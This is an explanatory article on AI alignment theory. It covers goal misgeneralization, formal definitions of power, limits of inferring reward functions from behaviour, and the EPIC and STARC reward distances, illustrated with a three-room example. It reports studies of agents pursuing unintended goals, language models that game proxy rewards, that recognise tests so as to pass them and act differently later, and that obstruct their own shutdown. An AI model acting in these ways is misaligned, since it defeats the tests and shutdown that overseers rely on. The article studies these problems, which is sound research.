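# Formal models of power and the question of whether reinforcement-learning agents pursue the intended objective

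## Why behaviour alone does not show whether an agent is aligned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play video games and control robots, and they now also use it to train large language models. Researchers in the field of AI alignment study whether such systems do what the people who build or use them intend.

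Watching an agent is not enough to establish whether it is aligned, because its behaviour depends on both its objective and what it is able to do, and an observer sees only the behaviour. Agents with different objectives can behave alike for a long time, and when two agents behave differently, they may still have the same objective if one is less capable.

Großmann (2026) distinguishes two uses of "misaligned" in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. A system may be called misaligned because its behaviour or objectives depart from a target that somebody specified, or because it turns out to do harm. The second use makes a charge of misalignment almost impossible to refute, since after any bad outcome one can say that nobody intended it. An aligned system may also cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may cause none. Großmann therefore proposes specifying the target beforehand,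 much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time. Formal work on power needs the first use because it requires an objective that can be written down.

### States, rewards and policies

Most of that formal work uses the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions (what the agent can do in each state), and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, regardless of how the agent reached that state. A reward function assigns each state a number and represents the agent's objective. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state.

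The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks reward for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 received t steps ahead counts for γ^t now. A delay of ten steps leaves 0.35 of the reward when γ is 0.9, while a delay of three steps leaves less than 0.03 when γ is 0.3. An agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted, and one with a low γ gives little weight to reward beyond its next move. The optimal value of a state is the largest expected sum of discounted future reward that any policy can obtain from that state.

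"Objective" can mean several things here. The intended objective is what the people who build or use the agent want it to pursue. The reward function they train it on may capture that objective well or badly. The trained agent's goal may differ from both, and researchers have to infer it from the agent's behaviour. In the formal literature, what an agent "wants" or "values" means only what its reward function assigns high reward to.

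A terminal goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it values only as a means. Money is an instrumental goal for most people, including people with very different terminal goals, so seeing someone pursue money reveals little about their terminal goals.

### Three rooms

Suppose an agent starts in a state with two doors. The left door leads to room A. The right door leads to a hall, from which the agent enters either room B or room C. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there and collects that room's reward at every later step. The start and the hall carry no reward. The builders want the agent to end up in room C.

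An agent might value C at 1, A at 0.4 and B at 0. If it goes left, it collects 0.4 per step from the next step on, for a discounted total of 0.4γ/(1 − γ). If it goes right and then into C, it collects 1 per step but starts one step later, for a discounted total of γ²/(1 − γ). Going right is better whenever γ exceeds 0.4. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 3.6 for left and 8.1 for right, so the agent goes right and ends in C, as its builders want.

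A second agent has the same reward function and the same γ, but it cannot open the right-hand door. Room A is the best it can reach, so it goes there. Its behaviour differs from the first agent's even though its objective is the same. An observer who did not know about the door would conclude that this agent prefers A, and might try to correct an objective that was already right. A short-sighted agent can behave the same way even when both doors work. With γ at 0.3, going left is worth 0.17 and going right only 0.13, so an agent that values C most still goes to A.

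The opposite case pairs the able agent that wants C with an agent that values B at 1, A at 0.4 and C at 0. Both move right first, so they behave identically until the second move, even though their objectives are opposed on the point that matters most to the builders. The table below shows each combination of the two objectives and the two levels of ability, with γ at 0.9 throughout.

| Room the agent values most | Right-hand door | First move | Final room |
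|---|---|---|---|
| C (as intended) | opens | right | C |
| C (as intended) | stays shut | left | A |
| B | opens | right | B |
| B | stays shut | left | A |

An observer can tell from the first move whether the door opens, but not which objective the agent has. The final room reveals the objective only if the agent can get through the door. If the door is shut, an agent with the intended objective and an agent with the wrong one both end in A, so an observer could never tell them apart by their behaviour.

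### Mistaking a weak agent for a misaligned one

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent that showed both kinds of failure. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it does not know at the outset. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. In one test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In another, they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent navigated as skilfully as before and kept following the bot, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. Someone who checked only whether the agent completed the task would record two failures and miss that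 the second was more damaging. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this environment, while the agent that skilfully followed the bot got a large negative score.

The two failures also need different repairs. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give the example of a self-driving car that takes a route its passenger dislikes. The car may rank the routes differently from the passenger, or it may rank them the same way but be unable to work out which is best. A better route planner fixes the second problem but may do harm in the first case. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about agents that plan with an internal model of their environment. Improving the model reduces incompetence, but an agent whose internal measure of reward is skewed then plans more competently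 towards the wrong goal. In the three-room example, this corresponds to the engineer repairing the door for an agent that wants B.

An agent may also have no steady objective. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task repeatedly, in most cases at least 30 times, and split their errors into a consistent part (the same wrong answer each time) and a scattered part. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the scattered share became. Within one family of models, larger versions erred more consistently on easy questions, while on the hardest ones their errors tended to become more scattered, though that trend was noisy. The models date from 2025, and the trend may not hold for today's more capable ones. Scattered errors are poor evidence of a hidden goal. Consistent behaviour can also occur without one. The agent with the shut door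 goes to A every time and has exactly the objective its builders intended, so consistent error is weaker evidence of systematic misalignment than Hägele and colleagues take it to be.

### Good behaviour and a different goal

The best-known demonstration of the second case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as capably as before. They had learned to go right, which in training required the same behaviour as getting the coin, so even a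 perfect training record could not have shown which of the two an agent had learned.

The reward in this experiment was correctly given only for reaching the coin, but both goals led to the same behaviour in the training levels. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of those levels, the agents went for it far more reliably in the test. This is encouraging, but the method depends on knowing which two goals to separate. Even after the test, "go right" was one of several possible explanations for the agents' behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to favour it over "go to the tall wall at the end".

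The CoinRun agent that walks past a coin shows that competent, well-rewarded behaviour is compatible with a goal nobody intended, but it is a mild case. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that it would be unsurprising for artificial agents to be misaligned to some degree, and asks what reason there is to expect agents that care far too little about disempowering people. The CoinRun result gives no reason to expect misalignment of that kind.

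Unlike the CoinRun agents, a language model may be able to recognise that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the things that erode trust in safety assessments. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows, under explicit assumptions, that if models can tell a test from real use, two models with different objectives can pass the same finite set of tests and behave differently afterwards.

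### When the agent becomes more capable

The two locked-out agents in the table behave identically until somebody repairs the door, and then one goes to C and the other to B. A comparison made while both were locked out would correctly have found no difference in their behaviour.

Something similar happened in another experiment by Shah and colleagues. An agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. The intended behaviour was to chop sustainably. At first the agent was so unskilled that getting better at chopping always increased its reward, and its behaviour fitted "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" equally well. The difference showed only when the agent became skilled enough to strip most of its environments of trees. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint.

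*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) examines training rewards that are flawed proxies for what people want. Larger networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. With longer training, both scores rose at first, then diverged, and some of the shifts were abrupt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where high scores go with real quality early in training, but later the model finds outputs that score well for superficial reasons. A good result at one level of capability is therefore weak evidence about results at the next, especially where a sudden shift is possible.

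### What a formal notion of power might add

All of these cases require separating what an agent is pursuing from what it can do, and power is a natural candidate for describing the latter. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals", a definition some philosophers also use. A prisoner has little power because most goals are out of reach, whichever one the prisoner has. Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI who ran experiments on the idea, suggests imagining that you will have a goal but do not yet know which. You would probably gather money, contacts and knowledge. A position is powerful to the extent that it would serve you well whatever the goal turned out to be. In the three rooms, the hall is a more powerful position than room A. Turner and colleagues measure power by averaging optimal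 value over many reward functions.

Such a number might be useful in four ways, none of which follows from the definition alone.

A formal definition of power might measure capability without reference to the agent's goal. An agent that can open the right-hand door can reach three rooms, and an agent that cannot can reach one, whatever either of them wants. Such a measure is needed. Shah and colleagues call their definition of a capability provisional, and the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists how to model "more capable" among its open problems. A reader objected to Harris that a machine superb at making paperclips and useless for anything else would score low on an average over goals, yet most people would call it powerful. Harris replied that such a machine would first build up general-purpose power and then use it all up making paperclips.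 This reply describes how the machine's power would change over time, but it leaves open whether an average over goals is the right measure for a specialist.

Power might also predict which behaviours reveal little about an agent's goal. Suppose an observer knows that a far-sighted, able agent values one room at 1 and the other two at 0, and thinks each room equally likely to be the favourite. If the agent goes left, the observer knows that it favours A. If it goes right, the observer still can't tell whether it favours B or C. Moves towards powerful positions would then be poor evidence about terminal goals, because agents with many different goals make them. The same doubt arises with language models that obstruct their own shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* found one widely discussed test too confounded to separate a drive for survival from an attempt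 to finish the assigned task. How far the prediction holds depends on whether real agents' goals are distributed roughly as the theory assumes.

A third use would be to compare how two agents value situations, separately from how they value outcomes. The agent that wants B and the agent that wants C disagree completely about which room they prefer, yet each has the same reason to want to be in the hall. Harris treats agreement on terminal goals and agreement on instrumental goals as separate quantities and claims to measure each. If these measurements work, they could show where two agents will compete for the same position even though neither cares about the other's goal. They could also be misleading, since two agents may rate a position equally highly because each wants to occupy it alone.

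Finally, developers might use measures of power in training, either to limit an agent's power or to protect people's. UK AISI asks how safety and usefulness change when an agent is trained with a very low discount factor, so that it gives little weight to later advantage. The three-room example shows a drawback of this approach: with any γ below 0.4, the agent whose goal is C stays out of the hall and so never reaches the room its builders want it in. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead proposes that AI systems work to increase people's power, with extra weight against inequality and risk. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) calculates each person's power from their ability to attain each of many possible goals. Both designs need a model of what people could do and what they might come to want. If the model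 is poor in either respect, a system trained against it could increase measured power while leaving people with less actual power.

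## Proofs about what behaviour reveals of an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or from a long record of its behaviour. A reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a list of what to do in every state, and it lets an observer predict what the agent would do in new situations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function by watching it act optimally.

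In an MDP, an observer cannot work out an agent's goal from its actions, even with knowledge of the whole environment and the agent's action in every state. The goal does determine the actions, apart from ties between equally good ones. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) nevertheless says that we can "simply translate back and forth from goal space into action space", although it adds that people's goals are hard to determine in practice.

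In the three-room example, the observer knows that γ is 0.9 and that the start and the hall carry no reward, and sees the agent go right and enter C. So C must be worth at least as much as B, and A at most 0.9 times as much as C. Values for A, B and C of (0.4, 0, 1), (0.89, 0.99, 1) and (−50, 0, 1) all meet both conditions. Zero for every room also fits, because every choice is then equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates the general result, which Ng and Russell proved in 2000. A policy is optimal exactly when the reward function satisfies a set of linear inequalities, which an observer can compute from the environment and the policy. These inequalities define a region of reward functions that always includes the all-zero function.

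### Reward shaping

Work on speeding up training revealed one family of indistinguishable reward functions. An agent learns slowly when reward comes only at the end of a task, so engineers often add small rewards for progress. A careless addition changes what the agent learns to do. If an engineer rewarded the agent each time it entered the hall, and the agent could walk back out, it might collect more reward by going in and out than by reaching room C. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this problem.

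The engineer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and replaces the original reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. If it passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, then after discounting, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the third adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂). When these are summed, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀) and a final term that shrinks to zero because γ is below 1. The value of the starting state therefore changes by −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change, and the optimal policies remain optimal.

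Suppose B and C have a potential of −10, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The step out of the hall now carries an extra 0.9 × (−10) = −9, whichever room the agent enters, and each step spent in B or C carries an extra 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. The rewards for A, B and C therefore change from 0.4, 0 and 1 to 0.4, 1 and 2, and the agent loses 9 in the hall. Going right and entering C is now worth −8.1 + 16.2 = 8.1, the same as before, and going left is still worth 3.6. Nobody could tell the two reward functions apart by watching the agent in this building, even though one of them heavily penalises the hall.

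Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also does not change which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than these two can lead to a worse policy.

### What each kind of data leaves open

An observer who watches an agent in only one environment faces more ambiguity than shaping alone creates, because many other changes to the reward don't affect the agent's behaviour there. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much more in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They treat each kind of data as a function that takes a reward function and returns what the observer would see. If two reward functions produce the same output, no amount of that data can distinguish them. The table gives some of their results, all of which assume unlimited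 data and a fixed environment.

| What the observer has | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices of an agent that errs at random, and less often when errors cost more | Shaping, and how reward is divided among chance outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole courses of action, with the same kind of random error | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
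| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour of any length, with the same kind of random error | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

The agent in the second row is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × advantage). The advantage is how much the action is worth relative to the best one, and β measures how reliably the agent acts on such differences. In the three rooms, left is worth 4.5 less than right, so the agent goes left about 1% of the time when β is 1 and about 29% of the time when β is 0.2. An observer can infer from these frequencies how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, whereas a perfect agent would reveal only which it prefers. Skalse and colleagues find that, for the same reason, noisy comparisons carry more information than noiseless ones.

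The observer has to know β to use this information. An agent with β = 0.2 and rewards five times as large makes each choice with the same frequency as the agent with β = 1. Without β, the observer can't tell a strong preference carried out unreliably from a weak one carried out reliably, and so can't separate capability from objective even under this simple model of error.

How reward is divided among chance outcomes matters when the environment changes. Suppose a coin decides whether a door leads to B or to C, and the agent receives its reward on arrival. A reward of 1 in either room has the same average as a reward of 2 in B and 0 in C, so both produce the same behaviour. If the builders then fix the door so that it always leads to C, an agent with the first reward still has a reason to use it, but an agent with the second does not. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever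 the new environment's transitions differ from the old one's, the learned reward can have any expected value. Their proof needs rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this ambiguity disappears, but the ambiguity from shaping can remain.

Skalse and colleagues point out that most of this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to compute a good policy for the same environment. It matters more for alignment, because people usually want to know how a system will behave in situations nobody has observed yet.

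Recent work has found that these limits apply more broadly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that data on an agent's behaviour, however rich, identify rewards only up to shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why. The agent's choice in a state depends only on the differences in value between the available actions, so adding the same amount to all their values does not change its behaviour. The paper uses a convention to select one reward function from those that fit the data. This is useful for estimation, but the analyst chooses the convention, so it is not evidence of which reward function the agent has.

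### When the observer does not know how well the agent plans

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions, either perfectly or with errors of a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by its reward function R and its planner p, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. The observer sees the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it. A pair (p, R) fits if it produces the observed policy.

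Suppose that both doors in the three-room example work, that an agent goes left into A, and that the observer knows it would enter C if it were in the hall. Each row of the table below fully explains this behaviour. The last column gives the room the agent would choose if it kept its reward function but had a perfect maximiser as its planner.

| Planner | Value of A, B, C | Room chosen with a perfect planner |
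|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward perfectly | 1, 0, 0.4 | A |
| Maximises reward but never learned to open the right-hand door | 0.4, 0, 1 | C |
| Minimises reward perfectly | −1, 0, −0.4 | B |
| Produces this behaviour whatever its reward | any values | any room |

Like the two locked-out agents earlier, these four behave identically but could end up in different rooms once they become more capable.

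The last row is enough to prove that every reward function fits every policy. For any policy, one can define a planner that ignores its reward function and returns that policy, so any reward function can be paired with that planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. The third row is an instance of a more troublesome construction. For any planner p, define a planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), the original policy. When p is a perfect maximiser, −p is a perfect minimiser, so an agent that perfectly maximises R and an agent that perfectly minimises −R take the same action in every state of every environment. Observing them in a new environment therefore cannot distinguish them.

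Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function in a pair that fits produces the policy and takes only a few more instructions, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But several absurd pairs are almost that short, because each needs only the program for the policy and a few extra lines. One combines a planner that always returns the observed policy with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. A preference for simplicity therefore ranks these pairs at or near the top. It also doesn't separate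 a sensible pair from its opposite, because turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs.

This argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. One could invent a language that gives the sensible pair a one-character name, but that would build the answer into the language. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help much. Penalising complexity in the reward function alone does not help much either, since a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as a reward function can be.

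Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner in a correct explanation would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about which choices are rational.

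This evidence concerns people and may not apply to an artificial agent with a short planning program and a short reward function. For such an agent, simplicity would no longer count against the true explanation. But it would not single out that explanation either, because the agent's policy would also have a short description, and the absurd pairs would be about as simple as the true one. The problem of the opposite pair does not depend on the conjecture.

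Mistakes of this kind can lead to high regret, which is the reward a policy forgoes compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to an assistant that tries to serve a person but has no information about which reward function is right. Whatever policy the assistant follows, even a cautious one, some reward function gives it a regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

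Hardly anyone would take the perfect minimiser seriously, and people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about preferences and rationality that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

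For an artificial agent, some of the necessary assumptions may be factual and come from knowledge of how it was made. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to reward, so training is unlikely to produce a system that reliably minimises its reward. This is a good reason to dismiss the third row of the table, but it doesn't help us choose between the first two, because training could easily produce an agent that values A or an agent that never learned to open a door.

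### What makes the reward function identifiable

Changing the environment can help with that choice. Suppose an experimenter swaps rooms A and C, so that the left-hand door now leads to C. The agent that values A most goes right, and the agent that values C but can't open the right-hand door goes left. This separates a preference from a lack of skill, but only because the experimenter assumed that an agent that goes left does so to reach C. An agent that goes left whatever its reward would do so both before and after the swap.

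Amin and Singh studied how much an observer can learn from such experiments if the agent plans perfectly. They ignored differences in reward that don't affect behaviour in any environment, such as the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An experimenter who can build any environment from the same states can learn everything else about the rewards to any desired precision, unless the agent is indifferent between all states. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches. An agent that values A, B and C at 0.4, 0 and 1 would give up A for a gamble between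 B and C once the chance of C exceeded 40%. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also tested a version in which they could only move the walls of a maze. A simulated agent lived in a 10 by 10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value was more than 5 on average. When an algorithm chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with about 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The simulated agent planned perfectly, so these figures do not show how well the method would work on an agent whose skill is unknown.

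Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for agents that receive a bonus for varying their actions and so choose every action with nonzero probability. In one environment with n states and k actions, the reward function contains n × k unknown numbers. The agent's policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, which correspond to the values of the states. A second policy, from an agent with the same reward function but a different discount factor or different transitions, supplies further equations. If the two situations differ enough, the two policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant.

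In the three-rooms example, a second discount factor can distinguish the shaped reward function from the original. With γ at 0.9, the agent that loses 9 in the hall behaves exactly like the agent that loses nothing there. With γ at 0.5, the agent with the original reward function still goes right, since C is worth 0.5 to it and A only 0.4. The agent with the shaped reward function goes left, because the rewards in C no longer make up for the loss in the hall and going right is worth −3.5.

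This method requires the observer to know the discount factors and the transitions, and to be sure that the reward function stayed the same. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that two environments together still do not identify the reward function if one can shape the reward in each so that the results are identical. When the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the agent's choices can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Changing a trained AI system's discount factor would usually mean retraining it, and the retrained system might have acquired a different goal.

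Some of the newest work aims for less than the exact reward function. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that, if transitions are varied enough, an inferred reward can carry over to new environments even when the observer has not fully identified the reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that approximately reproduces how a player responds to an opponent. These weaker aims are suited to predicting behaviour, provided the proofs cover the new situations.

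The other way to get a more definite answer is to assume more about the agent. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward function has a particular structure, such as sparsity. Other researchers assume a particular kind of error, for instance that the agent is short-sighted, and infer its preferences and the extent of the error together. This can work well if the assumption is right, but if it is wrong, more data may only make the observer more confident in a false conclusion. For example, if the agent that never learned to open the right-hand door goes left a hundred times, an observer who assumes that errors are random will take this as overwhelming evidence that it prefers A. Cao and colleagues note that many common methods implicitly treat the agent as short-sighted. Skalse and colleagues note that people who demonstrate a task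 are rarely perfect, and rarely imperfect in just the way the algorithm assumes.

### Evidence from outside the agent's behaviour

The proofs limit what an observer can infer from behaviour alone, though other evidence may still reveal an agent's objective. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this limit with a poker game in which Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely hand of Bob's could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are opposites, but both lead her to call.

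If Alice were a computer program, reading its code could settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A reader can tell which program is trying to win money, as long as the variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents that chance. A trained neural network has no such labels, so researchers who look inside one must first establish what its internal quantities represent, which requires evidence other than the agent's choices.

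## Measures that separate an agent's objective from its capability

Engineers sometimes already have the reward function, because they wrote it themselves or trained a separate model on people's judgements to produce rewards. They can then compare it directly with the reward function they intended, without inferring it from behaviour. This comparison does not require an agent to act, so the result does not depend on an agent's competence.

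The usual alternative is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a bad result may mean either that the reward is wrong or that training failed to optimise a correct reward, and that a good result may hide an error that the test did not expose. For example, an agent that values room C at 1, B at 0.4 and A at 0 goes to C, as its builders want. If somebody later locks C, the agent goes to B, the room they want least.

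### Distances between reward functions

Shaping and rescaling change the numbers in a reward function without changing which policies are best, so a useful distance has to ignore both. Gleave and colleagues' distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping first. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

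where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn from distributions that the analyst chooses. If shaping raises the potential of s′, the reward for entering s′ goes up and the average reward for leaving it goes down, and the two changes cancel. The next step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen range of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. A correlation ignores scale and added constants. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

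In the three-room example, suppose the coverage distribution draws the current and next states independently, with all five states equally likely. The correlation between the reward function that favours C and the one that favours B is −0.30, so the EPIC distance between them is 0.81. The distance between the reward functions of the two agents that favour C is 0, even though one of these agents cannot open the right-hand door.

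A small distance limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for R₂ and its principal cares about R₁, the loss compared with the best policy for R₁ is at most

16K‖R₁‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R₁‖ measures the size of the rewards, and K grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the agents actually make. The limit is loose. For the two agents in the three rooms it exceeds 1,500, while the true loss is 8.1. Its value is that the loss must shrink to zero as the distance does, even in environments nobody has tested.

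Gleave and colleagues tested how well the distance predicts results in a simulated maze where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They trained new agents on several reward functions and scored them by the true reward function, first in the original maze and then with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward function used in training | EPIC distance from the true one | True return, original maze | True return, altered maze |
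|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | about 0 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons of behaviour | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", designed to fool the measure | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

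The method that infers rewards from demonstrations trains an agent alongside the reward function. These agents did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, even though the inferred reward functions were poor. Judging the reward functions by the agents' behavior there would have been misleading.

The last row shows where EPIC fails. The Mirage function matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The distances in the table use transitions from an agent that moves at random and rarely reaches that spot. When Gleave and colleagues mixed in transitions from an expert, which gets around the wall, the distance rose to 0.40. Comparing reward functions directly therefore avoids the problem of weak agents, but the analyst still has to think of the situations in which the functions might differ.

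Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, tie the comparison to a particular environment. Their method, Standardised Reward Comparison, first removes shaping and any difference in how a reward function divides reward among chance outcomes. One way to do this is to fix a reference policy, for instance one that acts at random, and compute

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V gives the value of each state under the reference policy and the average runs over the next states S′ that the environment can actually produce. The result is how much better or worse an action is than the reference policy's average in that state. The method then divides c(R) by its size, n(c(R)), and measures the distance m between the two results:

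d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂))).

With γ at 0.9 and a reference policy that picks doors at random, the agent whose goal is C gets 0.225 for going right, −0.225 for going left, 4.5 for entering C and −4.5 for entering B. The agent whose goal is B gets the same values at the first doors, but in the hall it gets −4.5 for entering C and 4.5 for entering B. Using Euclidean lengths, the distance between the two objectives is 1.998, where 2 means complete opposites.

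Skalse and colleagues prove a guarantee in each direction. Write J₁ for a policy's expected discounted reward under R₁. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U. The loss is thus a limited share of everything there was to gain or lose. There is also always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least another constant L times the same product. A small distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has neither property. Its limit depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge when little is at stake in practice, and it can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank all policies alike.

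In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the actual loss, compared with 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. Larger environments require estimates from samples, which are less exact. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two reward functions that differed only by shaping and so had a true distance of 0. They estimated 1.71 for the reversed reward, so the estimates were in the right order despite their incorrect sizes.

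The choice between the two distances depends on whether the environment might change. The shaped reward function from the previous section gives −9 for passing through the hall and 0.4, 1 and 2 in rooms A, B and C. In this building it produces the same behaviour as the original, and its STARC distance from the original is 0. If it is treated as a rule about states that would hold in any building, its EPIC distance from the original is 0.51. This difference affects behaviour if someone adds a door from the start straight into B. An agent with the original reward function still goes to C, but an agent with the shaped one takes the new door, because B is worth 9 to it and C only 8.1. EPIC's drawback, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is that it evaluates a learned reward function outside its training data, where the function's values are inaccurate.

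Tying the measure to an environment also makes it depend on capability again. If the right-hand door is shut, the agent whose objective is B and the agent whose objective is C rank all the remaining policies identically, and the STARC distance between them falls from 1.998 to 0. Modelling a weak agent as an agent in a smaller environment will therefore make it appear aligned with almost every other agent.

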